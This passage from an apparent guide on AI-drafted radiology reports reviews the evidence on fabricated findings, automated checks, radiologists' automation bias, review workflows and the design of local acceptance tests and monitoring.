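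The guarantee covers only what the developers counted as an error. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared 970 drafts, ten for each of 97 examinations, with the X-rays and considered 39.4% of the drafts acceptable. Developers often use a program called CheXbert for this judgement instead. It reduces the draft and the original report to lists of findings and compares them, but its scores had no positive correlation with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13). A system calibrated with CheXbert could therefore meet its target and still let through many unacceptable drafts. The result also weakens the evidence for CheXPoT, since the counts in the table above come from CheXbert.

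The scoring method GREEN did much better, with a correlation of 0.70. CheXbert did poorly partly because the original reports served as the answer key, and the radiologists also judged 30 of those 97 reports unacceptable.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues also tested methods that offer the radiologist a set of drafts, aiming for at least one acceptable draft 70% of the time. They set the thresholds with CheXbert and checked the results against the radiologists' verdicts. One method met the target but offered more than nine of the ten drafts on average. Another offered about five and fell slightly short, at 67% to 68%. Few radiologists would read five drafts for a two-in-three chance of an acceptable one when they could dictate the report themselves.

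Withholding a whole draft because of one doubtful sentence can also be wasteful. If each sentence in a correct ten-sentence draft had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the software would withhold about 40% of such drafts. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for medical summaries that flags doubtful sentences for review and keeps the rest. It also looks for important information that the summary left out. Flagging seems better suited to radiology than withholding, because the radiologist can still see the doubtful sentence and compare it with the image.

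### A second language model as proofreader

A language model can also proofread a report without seeing the image. It can detect contradictions, such as a right pneumothorax in the findings and a left one in the impression. But if both sections mention the same invented fracture, there is no contradiction to detect. Proofreading is therefore much better suited to dictated and rewritten reports than to drafts generated from images.

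RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a study at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The researchers trained Llama 3 further on reports with planted errors, then used it and GPT-4 to check 55,339 real reports for reversed negations, left-right confusion, wrong comparisons over time and transcription errors. The two models jointly flagged 606 reports, or about one in 90.

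Two radiologists reviewed 200 of those reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 (49.5%), and at least one did in 163 (81.5%). They disagreed about 64 reports, which makes it hard to give a single accuracy figure. One alarm in 90 reports would add little work, even if only half the alarms were right. But the radiologists reviewed only flagged reports, so the study didn't measure how many errors the models missed. Requiring both models to agree probably reduced false alarms but increased the number of missed errors.

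*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 256 imaging reports, making four versions of each with deliberately introduced errors. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the faulty reports and Llama 3.3 flagged 54.0%. They did best on inappropriate recommendations, such as an urgent scan after a normal result, and worst on physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 caught only 34% of the impossible statements in MRI reports. It also missed about half of the MRI reports with a finding in the wrong place, an error that could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

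According to the paper's summary, the models failed to detect most clinically consequential errors. For GPT-4.1, this is true only if detection includes naming the type of error correctly, which the model did for 48.2% of the reports. A radiologist could still benefit from a warning that names the wrong type. Every report in the test contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms, and a checker that flagged every report would have scored 100% for detection. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues also used a basic prompt without examples, and newer models may do better.

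Results on real errors have been more encouraging. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that radiologists at one hospital had made and later corrected. With a carefully developed prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors in 100 faulty reports and wrongly flagged 3% of 100 error-free reports. Senior radiologists found 78% of the errors and flagged no error-free reports. If 1% of reports were faulty, roughly one in five of DeepSeek-R1's alarms would be correct at these rates.

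DeepSeek-R1 found only 10 of the 19 "addition" errors, probably the category closest to fabrication, while junior radiologists found 84%. With so few cases, the model's true rate could be from about 32% to 73%, and it found 81% of the additions in a larger test set. But the researchers had used DeepSeek-R1 to suggest possible errors when preparing the answer key, which may have favoured it. They also excluded any report where confirming the mistake would require looking at the image again, so the study does not cover false findings that are consistent with the rest of the text.

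The largest evaluation comes from two hospitals in Yunnan, China. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3 on 95,582 real X-ray, CT and MRI reports from one of them. Two senior radiologists had found at least one error in 4.6% of the reports. The errors ranged from typing mistakes to diagnoses in the impression that had no basis in the findings. Qwen3 caught 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain errors, which implies that it wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the sound ones. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about two-thirds of its flags would still have been right if only 1% of the reports had been faulty.

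This is far better than the result with planted errors, and the type of error probably explains part of the gap. Many real mistakes are plain contradictions or wrong words, and the Yunnan prompt was written for the study's own list of errors. Qwen3 did less well when it had to compare sections, and 75% of the contradictions it reported between the findings and the impression were real. Its balanced accuracy, which keeps the many error-free reports from dominating the score, was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

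The 99% figure still needs independent confirmation. Before settling their differences, the two senior radiologists agreed with each other less than Qwen3 later agreed with their final labels (0.79 against 0.94 on equivalent scales). This is possible if their discussions corrected careless slips. But each radiologist labelled more than 140,000 reports across the two hospitals. That would take nearly 2,200 hours at 56 seconds per report, the pace of the fastest radiologist in a separate part of the study, so some mistakes probably remain in the final labels.

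Wang and colleagues estimate that such a proofreader costs less than half a cent per report, so even a modest benefit could justify using it. But it should not count as a check on whether the findings are true.

### The claim of an 86.4% reduction

In step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) credit the method with "up to 86.4% hallucination reduction" in the abstract of their review, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*. The body of the review defines this figure as the share of "evaluated comparisons" in which hallucinations fell, although the abstract's wording suggests that the method can eliminate 86 of every 100 hallucinations.

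The 86.4% figure comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, where it is also the share of comparisons in which prompting reduced hallucinations. It doesn't measure how far they fell. For example, if the hallucination rate dropped from 20% to 19% in 19 out of 22 comparisons, the share would be 86.4%, although the prompting had prevented only one hallucination in 20.

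Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting can help, although hallucinations persist. However, their benchmark tests models on medical questions, not on drafting reports from scans. By contrast, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found that, among 15 models, those built to reason step by step hallucinated slightly more often than the rest (68.7% against 64.7%), apparently because an early false premise carried through the reasoning. The two groups differ in other ways, so this small gap is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. Still, a hospital should not accept 86.4% as an estimate of what changing the prompt will achieve.

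### Checks in products and checks in papers

Few of these checks are documented in systems that hospitals use. Northwestern supplies the prior study to its model in everyday care, and Microsoft's PowerScribe can show the image markings behind an AI finding. Detection programs are widely available, but companies sell them to find disease, not to check another model's draft. A hospital could compare a detector's results with the draft and show the radiologist any disagreement, if the detector's authorisation allows this use.

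The evidence for resampling, conformal prediction and CheXPoT comes from research, and Guo and colleagues describe their own system as a prototype. Proofreading has the largest tests on real reports, but all four studies used past reports, so none measured how radiologists respond to the alarms during a shift. Vendors may run unpublished checks. A hospital should ask what each check examines, how many true findings it removes, and whether the radiologist can see what it removed.

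## Arranging review by radiologists

Hospitals that use drafts generated from images rely on a radiologist to read the scan, correct the draft and sign the report. Automatic checks may remove some false statements first, but the radiologist has to catch the rest. At Northwestern, peer reviewers found no significant difference in quality between reports written with and without drafts, so review seems to work at least tolerably well. It is much harder to find out how often a radiologist signs a draft that still contains a fabricated sentence.

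### Reading with a draft

Eun Kyoung Hong led a study in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, first without draft reports and then with drafts by AIRead. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, the average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. On a subset of 258 X-rays, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of abnormalities they found) rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened central chest and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura. Two chest radiologists scored the quality of the reports, and the median was 4.5 out of 5 both with and without drafts.

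The session with drafts came second, so practice or memory could explain part of the improvement. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* also reports that one of the radiologists distrusted the drafts throughout and took longer with them. The software therefore saved no time for the radiologist a hospital may most want checking its drafts.

One X-ray from the study shows how a draft can change a conclusion. Three of the five radiologists had reported a nodule. After seeing a draft that mentioned "granulomatous calcifications", four used that term and only one still reported a nodule. These calcifications are usually harmless scars from an old infection, whereas a nodule may need a follow-up scan for cancer. The draft may have spared the patient a scan if it was right, but if it was wrong, most of the radiologists repeated its error.

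Hong also led a study of KARA-CXR, with five radiologists and 756 X-rays. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that the average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds during the study, while the share of drafts the radiologists accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The article attributes the rise to growing trust. But if the software and the mix of X-rays stayed the same, the drafts were no better at the end than at the beginning. The radiologists may have stopped making pointless changes or stopped checking as carefully, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate.

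Radiologists can also make a good draft worse. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had two medical students and six trainee radiologists at a German hospital report 35 bedside chest X-rays in free text, in an empty template, and in a template that software had already filled in. The template had a fixed list of findings, each graded from absent to severe. The researchers compared the reports with the majority view of six experts using kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

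| Way of reporting | Time per X-ray | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 seconds | 0.58 |
| Empty template | 37 seconds | 0.60 |
| Template filled in by software | 25 seconds | 0.71 |
| Software alone | – | 0.81 |

The readers did better with the software than without it, but they would have done better still by leaving its answers unchanged. On balance, their changes moved the reports away from the experts' view. The software had an advantage because its developers trained it on X-rays from the same hospital. Even so, edits don't always improve a report, and a hospital that measures review by how much radiologists change wouldn't learn whether their edits helped.

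### What happens to planted errors

Researchers can measure how well review works by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many remain when the radiologist signs. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. For 20 chest CT scans, they had GPT-4 insert the findings from the original reports into a standard template. For half the scans, they also had GPT-4 introduce one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission. A radiologist and two trainees then wrote final reports, starting from one of these drafts for some scans and from an ordinary template of normal findings for others.

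The median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts, but one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. Another experienced radiologist checked the final reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in those that started from a draft (about eight in 30 reports) and 0.38 in the others (about 11 in 29). These are far too few errors to show whether the error rates of the two methods differ.

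Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the planted errors remained in the final reports. About 15 of the 30 drafts should have contained some, so there were at least 15 planted errors and possibly as many as 45. If most were serious, the readers must have removed a good number of them, because only about eight serious errors of any origin remained. But GPT-4 may have planted many minor errors, which the final count would not include.

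The display probably helped readers notice false findings, because the software highlighted every abnormal statement in the draft, whether or not it was true. An invented effusion would therefore stand out. If GPT-4 had deleted a real effusion instead, the reader would have seen an ordinary sentence about a normal pleura, without highlighting. Four of the seven authors work for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

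The clearest count of errors that survive a doctor's review comes from messages to patients rather than imaging reports. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average, the doctors failed to fix two-thirds of these faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Of the 20 doctors, 90% considered the drafts trustworthy.

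Radiologists might do better, since examining the image is the core of their job, while many doctors see answering messages as a chore. They also do quite well when they know they are looking for errors. Yi and colleagues describe a study in which Gertz and colleagues added omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right to a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. The fastest reader needed 25.1 seconds per report, more than the 14 seconds that AIRead's drafts saved on a chest X-ray, although the reports in the two studies may have differed in length.

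*RadMatch* describes a test in which four radiologists marked errors in reports with a known number of planted ones. They marked an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four planted, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. Even if everything they marked was a planted error, they missed at least 10% in the first group and 16% in the second. Radiologists probably miss more errors in everyday review, when they are trying to finish a worklist, than in a test where their task is to find errors.

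No published study appears to have counted how many planted errors radiologists leave in drafts generated from images when they sign them. This gap is remarkable because these products depend on radiologists' review as a safeguard, and a study to fill it would not be expensive.

### Wrong labels and marks

There is much more research on how radiologists respond to other kinds of wrong suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

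These percentages compare cases with right and wrong suggestions but don't show how the same radiologists would have done on the same cases without suggestions, so some of the gap could come from harder cases. But inexperienced radiologists also moved further towards a category that was too high, as one would expect if the suggestion was influencing them.

In a 2026 study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, ten people who read mammograms professionally examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the program missed the cancer in 14 cases. For these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the program, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

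Eye tracking showed that they also looked a little less intently at these cases, with 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second instead of 0.47. AuntMinnie reports that each fixation was also shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but the researchers' conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports that difference for cases with false marks instead. Either way, the changes in gaze are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

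False marks did less harm. In healthy patients with a false mark, the readers were right more often with the program than without it (39% against 21%). The program gives each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, where the three marks scored only 10% to 35%, the number of readers who wrongly reported something fell from six to two with the program.

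Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* that false marks by AI software misled the least experienced readers. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 brain scans, and the software put at least one false mark on half of the scans. Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the spot the software falsely marked. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings with and without the software.

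The software also helped the beginners, who found all the aneurysms with it and 69% without it. Kim and colleagues probably strengthened its influence by showing everyone five examples in which it was right and then telling them to look at its marks first. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A false finding in a draft could put the same pressure on a radiologist, particularly if the hospital's database keeps the draft.

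Experience protects readers from errors much more in some studies than in others. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainees written descriptions of breast scans with an estimated cancer risk. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior trainees' results hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. However, the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and a trained reader can reject an error that large more easily than a mammogram grade that is slightly too high.

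These experiments tested labels, marks and percentages rather than draft reports, and a radiologist might respond differently to a page of fluent prose. The nearest evidence comes from Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, who gave ten readers 100 chest cases with a suggested diagnosis and a written explanation from a language model. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a better-written explanation raised by 71% the odds that a reader accepted a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a rare cancer in a woman with a lump on her chest wall, and its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong diagnoses.

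Drafts will probably have a similar effect. A draft that omits a pneumothorax resembles a mammogram on which the program failed to mark the cancer, except that the draft may also state that there is no pneumothorax. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews this research and warns that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which do not establish how large the effects are. None of the review's nine main studies had radiologists edit a draft. One found that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in using AI, so a hospital should not expect a training course to solve the problem.

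### The "basilar ganglia"

In August 2025, The Verge reported that a fabricated body part had appeared in a paper by Google researchers. The paper, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), introduced a family of medical models called Med-Gemini. In one example, the model reported that a head CT scan showed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", an area of brain tissue that had died from lack of blood. The brain has no basilar ganglia, though it does have basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

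The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) says that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it before publication. The phrase also appeared in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), the blog post that announced the models. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google, which changed the word in the blog post without saying so. After Moore objected publicly, Google restored the original with a note. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article.

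Google called the use of "basilar" for "basal" a misspelling. The company said in a note that the model had learned this common transcription error from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. This is quite plausible, since speech recognition could easily confuse the two words and most radiologists would probably guess what the sentence meant. Maulin Shah, the chief medical information officer of the hospital group Providence, was more concerned, saying, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Doctors may treat a problem in the basilar artery very differently from one in the basal ganglia.

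The case is weak evidence about radiologists, because the people who read the paper were not signing a report on a patient. But it does show that many qualified readers can miss a false term that looks almost right. The paper may have made this more likely by presenting the example as a success, in which the model had found something missing from the radiologist's report, so readers had little reason to examine the wording.

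### How many fabrications reach the record

Suppose that 10% of drafts contain a fabrication and that radiologists miss 30% of those. Then for every 1,000 signed reports:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 30 reports with a fabrication

The 10% is within the range for the five models in Seoul. The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it for radiology drafts. The next table keeps the 10% and replaces the 30% with miss rates from the studies of planted errors.

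| Who missed the errors | Share missed | Signed reports with a fabrication, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists looking for errors in text | 10.7% | 11 |
| Attending radiologists and trainees doing the same | 20.0% | 20 |
| Illustration | 30.0% | 30 |
| Primary care doctors editing drafted messages | 66.6% | 67 |

The true number could be higher, because a faulty draft may contain several fabrications. If each faulty draft contains two, and the radiologist has a 30% chance of missing each one independently of the other, the radiologist will miss at least one in 51% of these drafts. That would leave 51 reports in every 1,000 with at least one fabrication.

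Most of these fabrications might do little harm. RadMatch's developers meant all of their planted errors to be clinically significant, but radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant. If the same rate held here, about nine of the 30 reports would contain a significant fabrication.

A hospital also has to consider the benefits of the drafts. In Hong's study, they saved 14.4 seconds per X-ray, and at that rate 1,000 drafts would save four hours of a radiologist's time. The drafts might also reveal abnormalities that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. Reports written without drafting software contain errors too. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* documents 117 errors in 800 consecutive emergency reports, most often omissions.

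Better drafts may well make radiologists careless, but they should still reduce the number of fabrications in signed reports. If only 1% of drafts contained a fabrication, a radiologist who signed every draft unread would let through ten per 1,000, a third of the number in the first calculation. The more serious danger is that this radiologist would also miss everything the draft left out. Hospitals should therefore arrange review so that radiologists read the image as well as check the text.

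### Reading before seeing the draft

Samir Abboud of Northwestern recommends that radiologists reach a conclusion before seeing the draft. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this arrangement with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the software's answers immediately, while the other had to record their own answers before seeing the software's and could then change them.

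Participants who answered before seeing the software's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They also found the software less useful, understandably, since it had little effect on what they did. The software was more accurate than the participants, so ignoring it also had a drawback. For findings that threatened the animal's life, seeing the software's answer first made very little difference.

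Reading first took no longer overall, which surprised the researchers. But the participants only had to tick boxes. With a draft report, reading first would also eliminate any saving in reading time.

A study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan gives less support for having radiologists read the images before they see a suggestion. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with suggested categories, and the researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion first followed it in 36.1% of cases, while those who read the mammogram first changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%.

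The two percentages measure slightly different things, because some radiologists in the AI-first cases might have chosen the wrong category anyway. Still, a third of cases is a large share in which to abandon a correct independent reading. A choice between neighbouring categories may be easier to reconsider than the presence of a fracture, which could explain why the veterinary radiologists changed their answers much less often.

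Reading the images before the draft is probably still the best protection against omissions, since the draft cannot yet distract the radiologist. It is effective only if the radiologist keeps a record. Pesapane's group suggests documenting the first impression, and a few dictated words such as "right pneumothorax, left effusion" would be enough. The software could then show where the draft differs. A hospital that doesn't have time to do this for every routine X-ray could reserve it for CT scans and emergency patients.

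### Marking doubtful sentences

The software could instead highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong. This would direct attention to the right places if the software could identify those sentences. Song's group found that readers and models worked together better when the model was more confident, which gives some support to showing confidence. But the models that Shin and colleagues tested gave high confidence ratings to most of their serious errors, so a model's own rating is a poor basis for highlighting.

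Automatic checks can instead choose which sentences to highlight, but RadFlag missed 72% of the hallucinated sentences in MedVersa's drafts. The missed sentences would not be highlighted, and a busy radiologist might take that to mean they were safe. Chen's mammography readers made this mistake when the program failed to mark a cancer.

Marks also take time to examine. In Chen's study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A nine-second increase on a chest X-ray would use up more than half of the time AIRead's drafts saved. Highlighting every abnormal finding, as Acosta and colleagues did, is simpler and doesn't require the software to detect its own errors. It makes false findings easy to spot but doesn't help radiologists notice omissions.

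### Linking sentences to the image

Some software, such as MAIRA-2, marks the part of the image behind each finding. Pesapane's study tested a similar feature, heatmaps that colour the areas that most influenced the software. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when they saw the suggestion first and 17.2% when they read the mammogram first. However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so they had more practice by then.

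An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found no such benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with deliberately biased software and 63.9% of the time when the software also explained its predictions. The difference was not statistically significant. Together, the two studies give only weak support for relying on image explanations to expose errors.

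*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) reports how long three radiologists spent reading chest X-rays with and without marks around suspected abnormalities. With the marks, they looked at the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray. They seem to have read the marked versions first, so some of the extra time may be because the X-rays were new to them.

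One of the three radiologists was very trusting of the software, agreeing with it 94.6% of the time and spending only about five seconds on each X-ray. When the software had missed an abnormality, this radiologist was right 16.7% of the time with the software's marks and 66.7% without them. The other two did slightly better on such X-rays with the marks than without. The number of X-rays was small, but a hospital that looked only at average performance could easily overlook a radiologist like this.

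### Shorter drafts

A shorter draft has fewer sentences to check and less room for invented detail. Nobody could compare a 275-word MedGemma draft from Seoul with an X-ray in 20 seconds. Similarly, doctors who use AI drafts to answer patients estimate that the drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

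In the German template study, switching from free text to an empty template saved 51 seconds per X-ray, and having software fill in the template saved only another 12. For the four more experienced readers, the additional saving was not statistically significant. This suggests that a department whose radiologists still write in free text could get most of the time savings without a model that can fabricate anything. However, the X-rays all came from intensive care, where a short list covers most of what doctors want to know. A template would suit a complicated CT scan much less well.

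The software can also offer one suggestion at a time. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted an average of 5.6 suggestions per report and rejected 4.2, so they were evidently not accepting everything by habit. But their acceptance rates ranged from 41% to 68%, and some of the rejected suggestions may have been true. Making about ten decisions per report could also become tiring over a shift of 100 X-rays.

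None of these studies compared how well radiologists catch the same errors in long and short drafts, so the case for brevity rests mainly on common sense. A shorter draft gives the radiologist less to check, but it can harm the patient if it omits a finding such as a fracture.

### A second radiologist

For the most dangerous findings, a hospital could have a second person read the scan. Breast screening programmes in some countries already do this, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers' decisions when the first reader is software and when it is a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was software. Second readers are apparently more willing to contradict software than a colleague.

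Final accuracy was still lower with software as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the software had correctly found. A second reading by another radiologist would take far more time than a draft saves on an ordinary X-ray. It makes more sense for a small group of cases, such as those where the radiologist's first impression conflicts with the draft about a pneumothorax.

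## Testing locally and monitoring in use

A hospital cannot use published studies to predict how often a drafting system will fabricate findings about its own patients. Huang, Zhu and Ni could not combine results across the 101 studies in their review, because no outcome had at least two studies with compatible tasks and usable data. In a practice parameter for imaging AI that it approved in 2026, the American College of Radiology asks departments to run a local acceptance test before using a product, monitor it for changes afterwards, and define in advance what would make them stop using it.

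### An acceptance test in shadow mode

A department testing an image-to-text system for chest X-rays first has to write down what counts as a fabrication, for example any statement that is false for the patient or that the software had no information to support. It also needs to count omissions separately. To grade severity, it could use the scale from *RADAR* (2026), a collection of CT reports with suggested corrections. A radiologist graded each correction as critical, moderate or negligible, taking into account the reason for the scan. A missed rib fracture, for example, could be graded as more serious after a fall than in a patient with a cough.

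The software then drafts reports in shadow mode on recent scans from every X-ray machine in the department, while radiologists report the same scans without seeing the drafts. This may be the department's last chance to collect reports that the software has not influenced.

Shadow mode can also expose weaknesses that laboratory tests miss. Tortus AI, whose software writes notes of medical consultations, tested a hallucination filter in the second phase of the AI Airlock. According to the company's account in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the filter cut the share of text passages with hallucinated content from 2.2% to 0.3% in virtual tests, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real consultations. The remaining share was about four times as high in the real notes, although MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the filter as consistently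 effective in both settings. A second safeguard, against users who try to manipulate the software, worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in practice, because real users were not trying to manipulate it.

Next, two radiologists judge the drafts and the original reports together, in random order and in the same layout, so that the style doesn't reveal the source. They need the images and any prior study, and they should mark every comparison and every mention of a telephone call. A coordinator can then check whether the writer of each report, human or software, had the information to support those statements.

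Including the original reports gives the department a baseline for the drafts. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes such a comparison for MAIRA-X, a system that also reports on tubes and lines. Radiologists found at least one critical error in 4.6% of its reports and in 3.0% of the original ones. A department that had reviewed only the drafts might have rejected the software over the 4.6%, without knowing that the rate for its radiologists' own reports was not much lower.

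The same study shows why one reader is not enough. At least two of its three reviewing radiologists agreed on only 20% of the corrections to the AI reports and 15% of the corrections to the originals. If the department used two readers and counted only the fabrications that both had marked, it could discard many real ones. Having a third radiologist settle every disagreement would be safer.

### Scans to add to the sample

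A random sample gives the overall rate but may include few of the scans where fabrications are most likely or most dangerous. For example, a sample of 300 X-rays has only a 26% chance of including a finding that appears on one X-ray in 1,000. The department should add known cases of the rare findings it worries about most, such as a pneumothorax or a widened central chest.

The hospital should also add normal scans to its test set, especially if most of its patients are seriously ill. Any abnormality in a draft report on a normal scan is false, so fabrications are easy to identify. Scans from patients without a prior study can be used to check whether the model writes "unchanged" when it has nothing to compare. Patients with breathing tubes, pacemakers or artificial joints are worth adding because a draft can get the device or its position wrong, and a misplaced tube may need moving at once.

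These additions distort the overall rate, so the department has to weight the results. Suppose it tests equal numbers of patients with and without a prior study, and finds fabrications in 1% of drafts for those with one and 6% for those without. The simple average is 3.5%, but if only 20% of the department's patients lack a prior study, the rate in everyday use would be 2% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%). Results from small groups are also uncertain. If a test of 50 patients with pacemakers finds no fabrications, the true rate for such patients could still be almost 6%.

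### How many reports to check

If a system fabricates something in a share p of its drafts, the chance that n drafts in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, finding no fabrications in 300 drafts is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% takes about 1,000 drafts without a fabrication. At 400 reports a day, a 1% rate would mean four faulty drafts daily. If radiologists missed 30% of them, the illustrative figure used earlier, slightly more than one faulty report a day would reach a patient's record.

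The test needs to be larger if the readers find any fabrications:

| Fabrications found | Drafts needed to rule out 1% | Drafts needed to rule out 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 1,580 |
| 2 | 630 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 775 | 2,585 |

These numbers hold only if the readers catch every error. The department can check this by planting a few known errors in the drafts. If the readers find 80% of the planted errors and no others, a test of 300 drafts rules out only error rates above about 1.25%.

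Collecting the drafts is easy, since this department handles 1,000 X-rays in two and a half days, but reading them takes more work. If two radiologists each spent one minute on every one of the 1,000 drafts and 1,000 original reports, they would need about 67 hours in total.

A requirement of no fabrications at all would also reject some good systems. A system that fabricated something in 0.3% of drafts, AIRead's rate in Seoul, would have only a 41% chance of producing 300 drafts without a fabrication. It makes more sense to set the strictest limit for critical fabrications and a looser limit for harmless ones.

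The department has to set the stopping rule before anyone sees the results. For critical fabrications, it could accept the system after 300 clean drafts, extend the test to 475 drafts if it finds one fabrication, and stop if it finds two. This rule is slightly lenient because it allows an extension: a system with a true rate of 1% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Adding reports until the numbers looked acceptable would make the test far weaker.

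A test of this size cannot show that drafts are as good as radiologists' reports. To reliably detect a difference like the one between 3.0% and 4.6%, a department would need about 2,200 reports of each kind, or fewer if errors in both kinds tended to fall on the same scans. A local test is mainly useful for catching a system that does much worse than its published results.

### What edits and corrections reveal

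Shadow mode cannot show how radiologists will use the drafts, so monitoring has to continue after the system is deployed. The easiest source of information is the edit log, which records the differences between each draft and the signed report. If radiologists keep deleting "unchanged" from the drafts of new patients, the log will show a pattern of invented comparisons. Fabrications that radiologists miss will not appear in the log.

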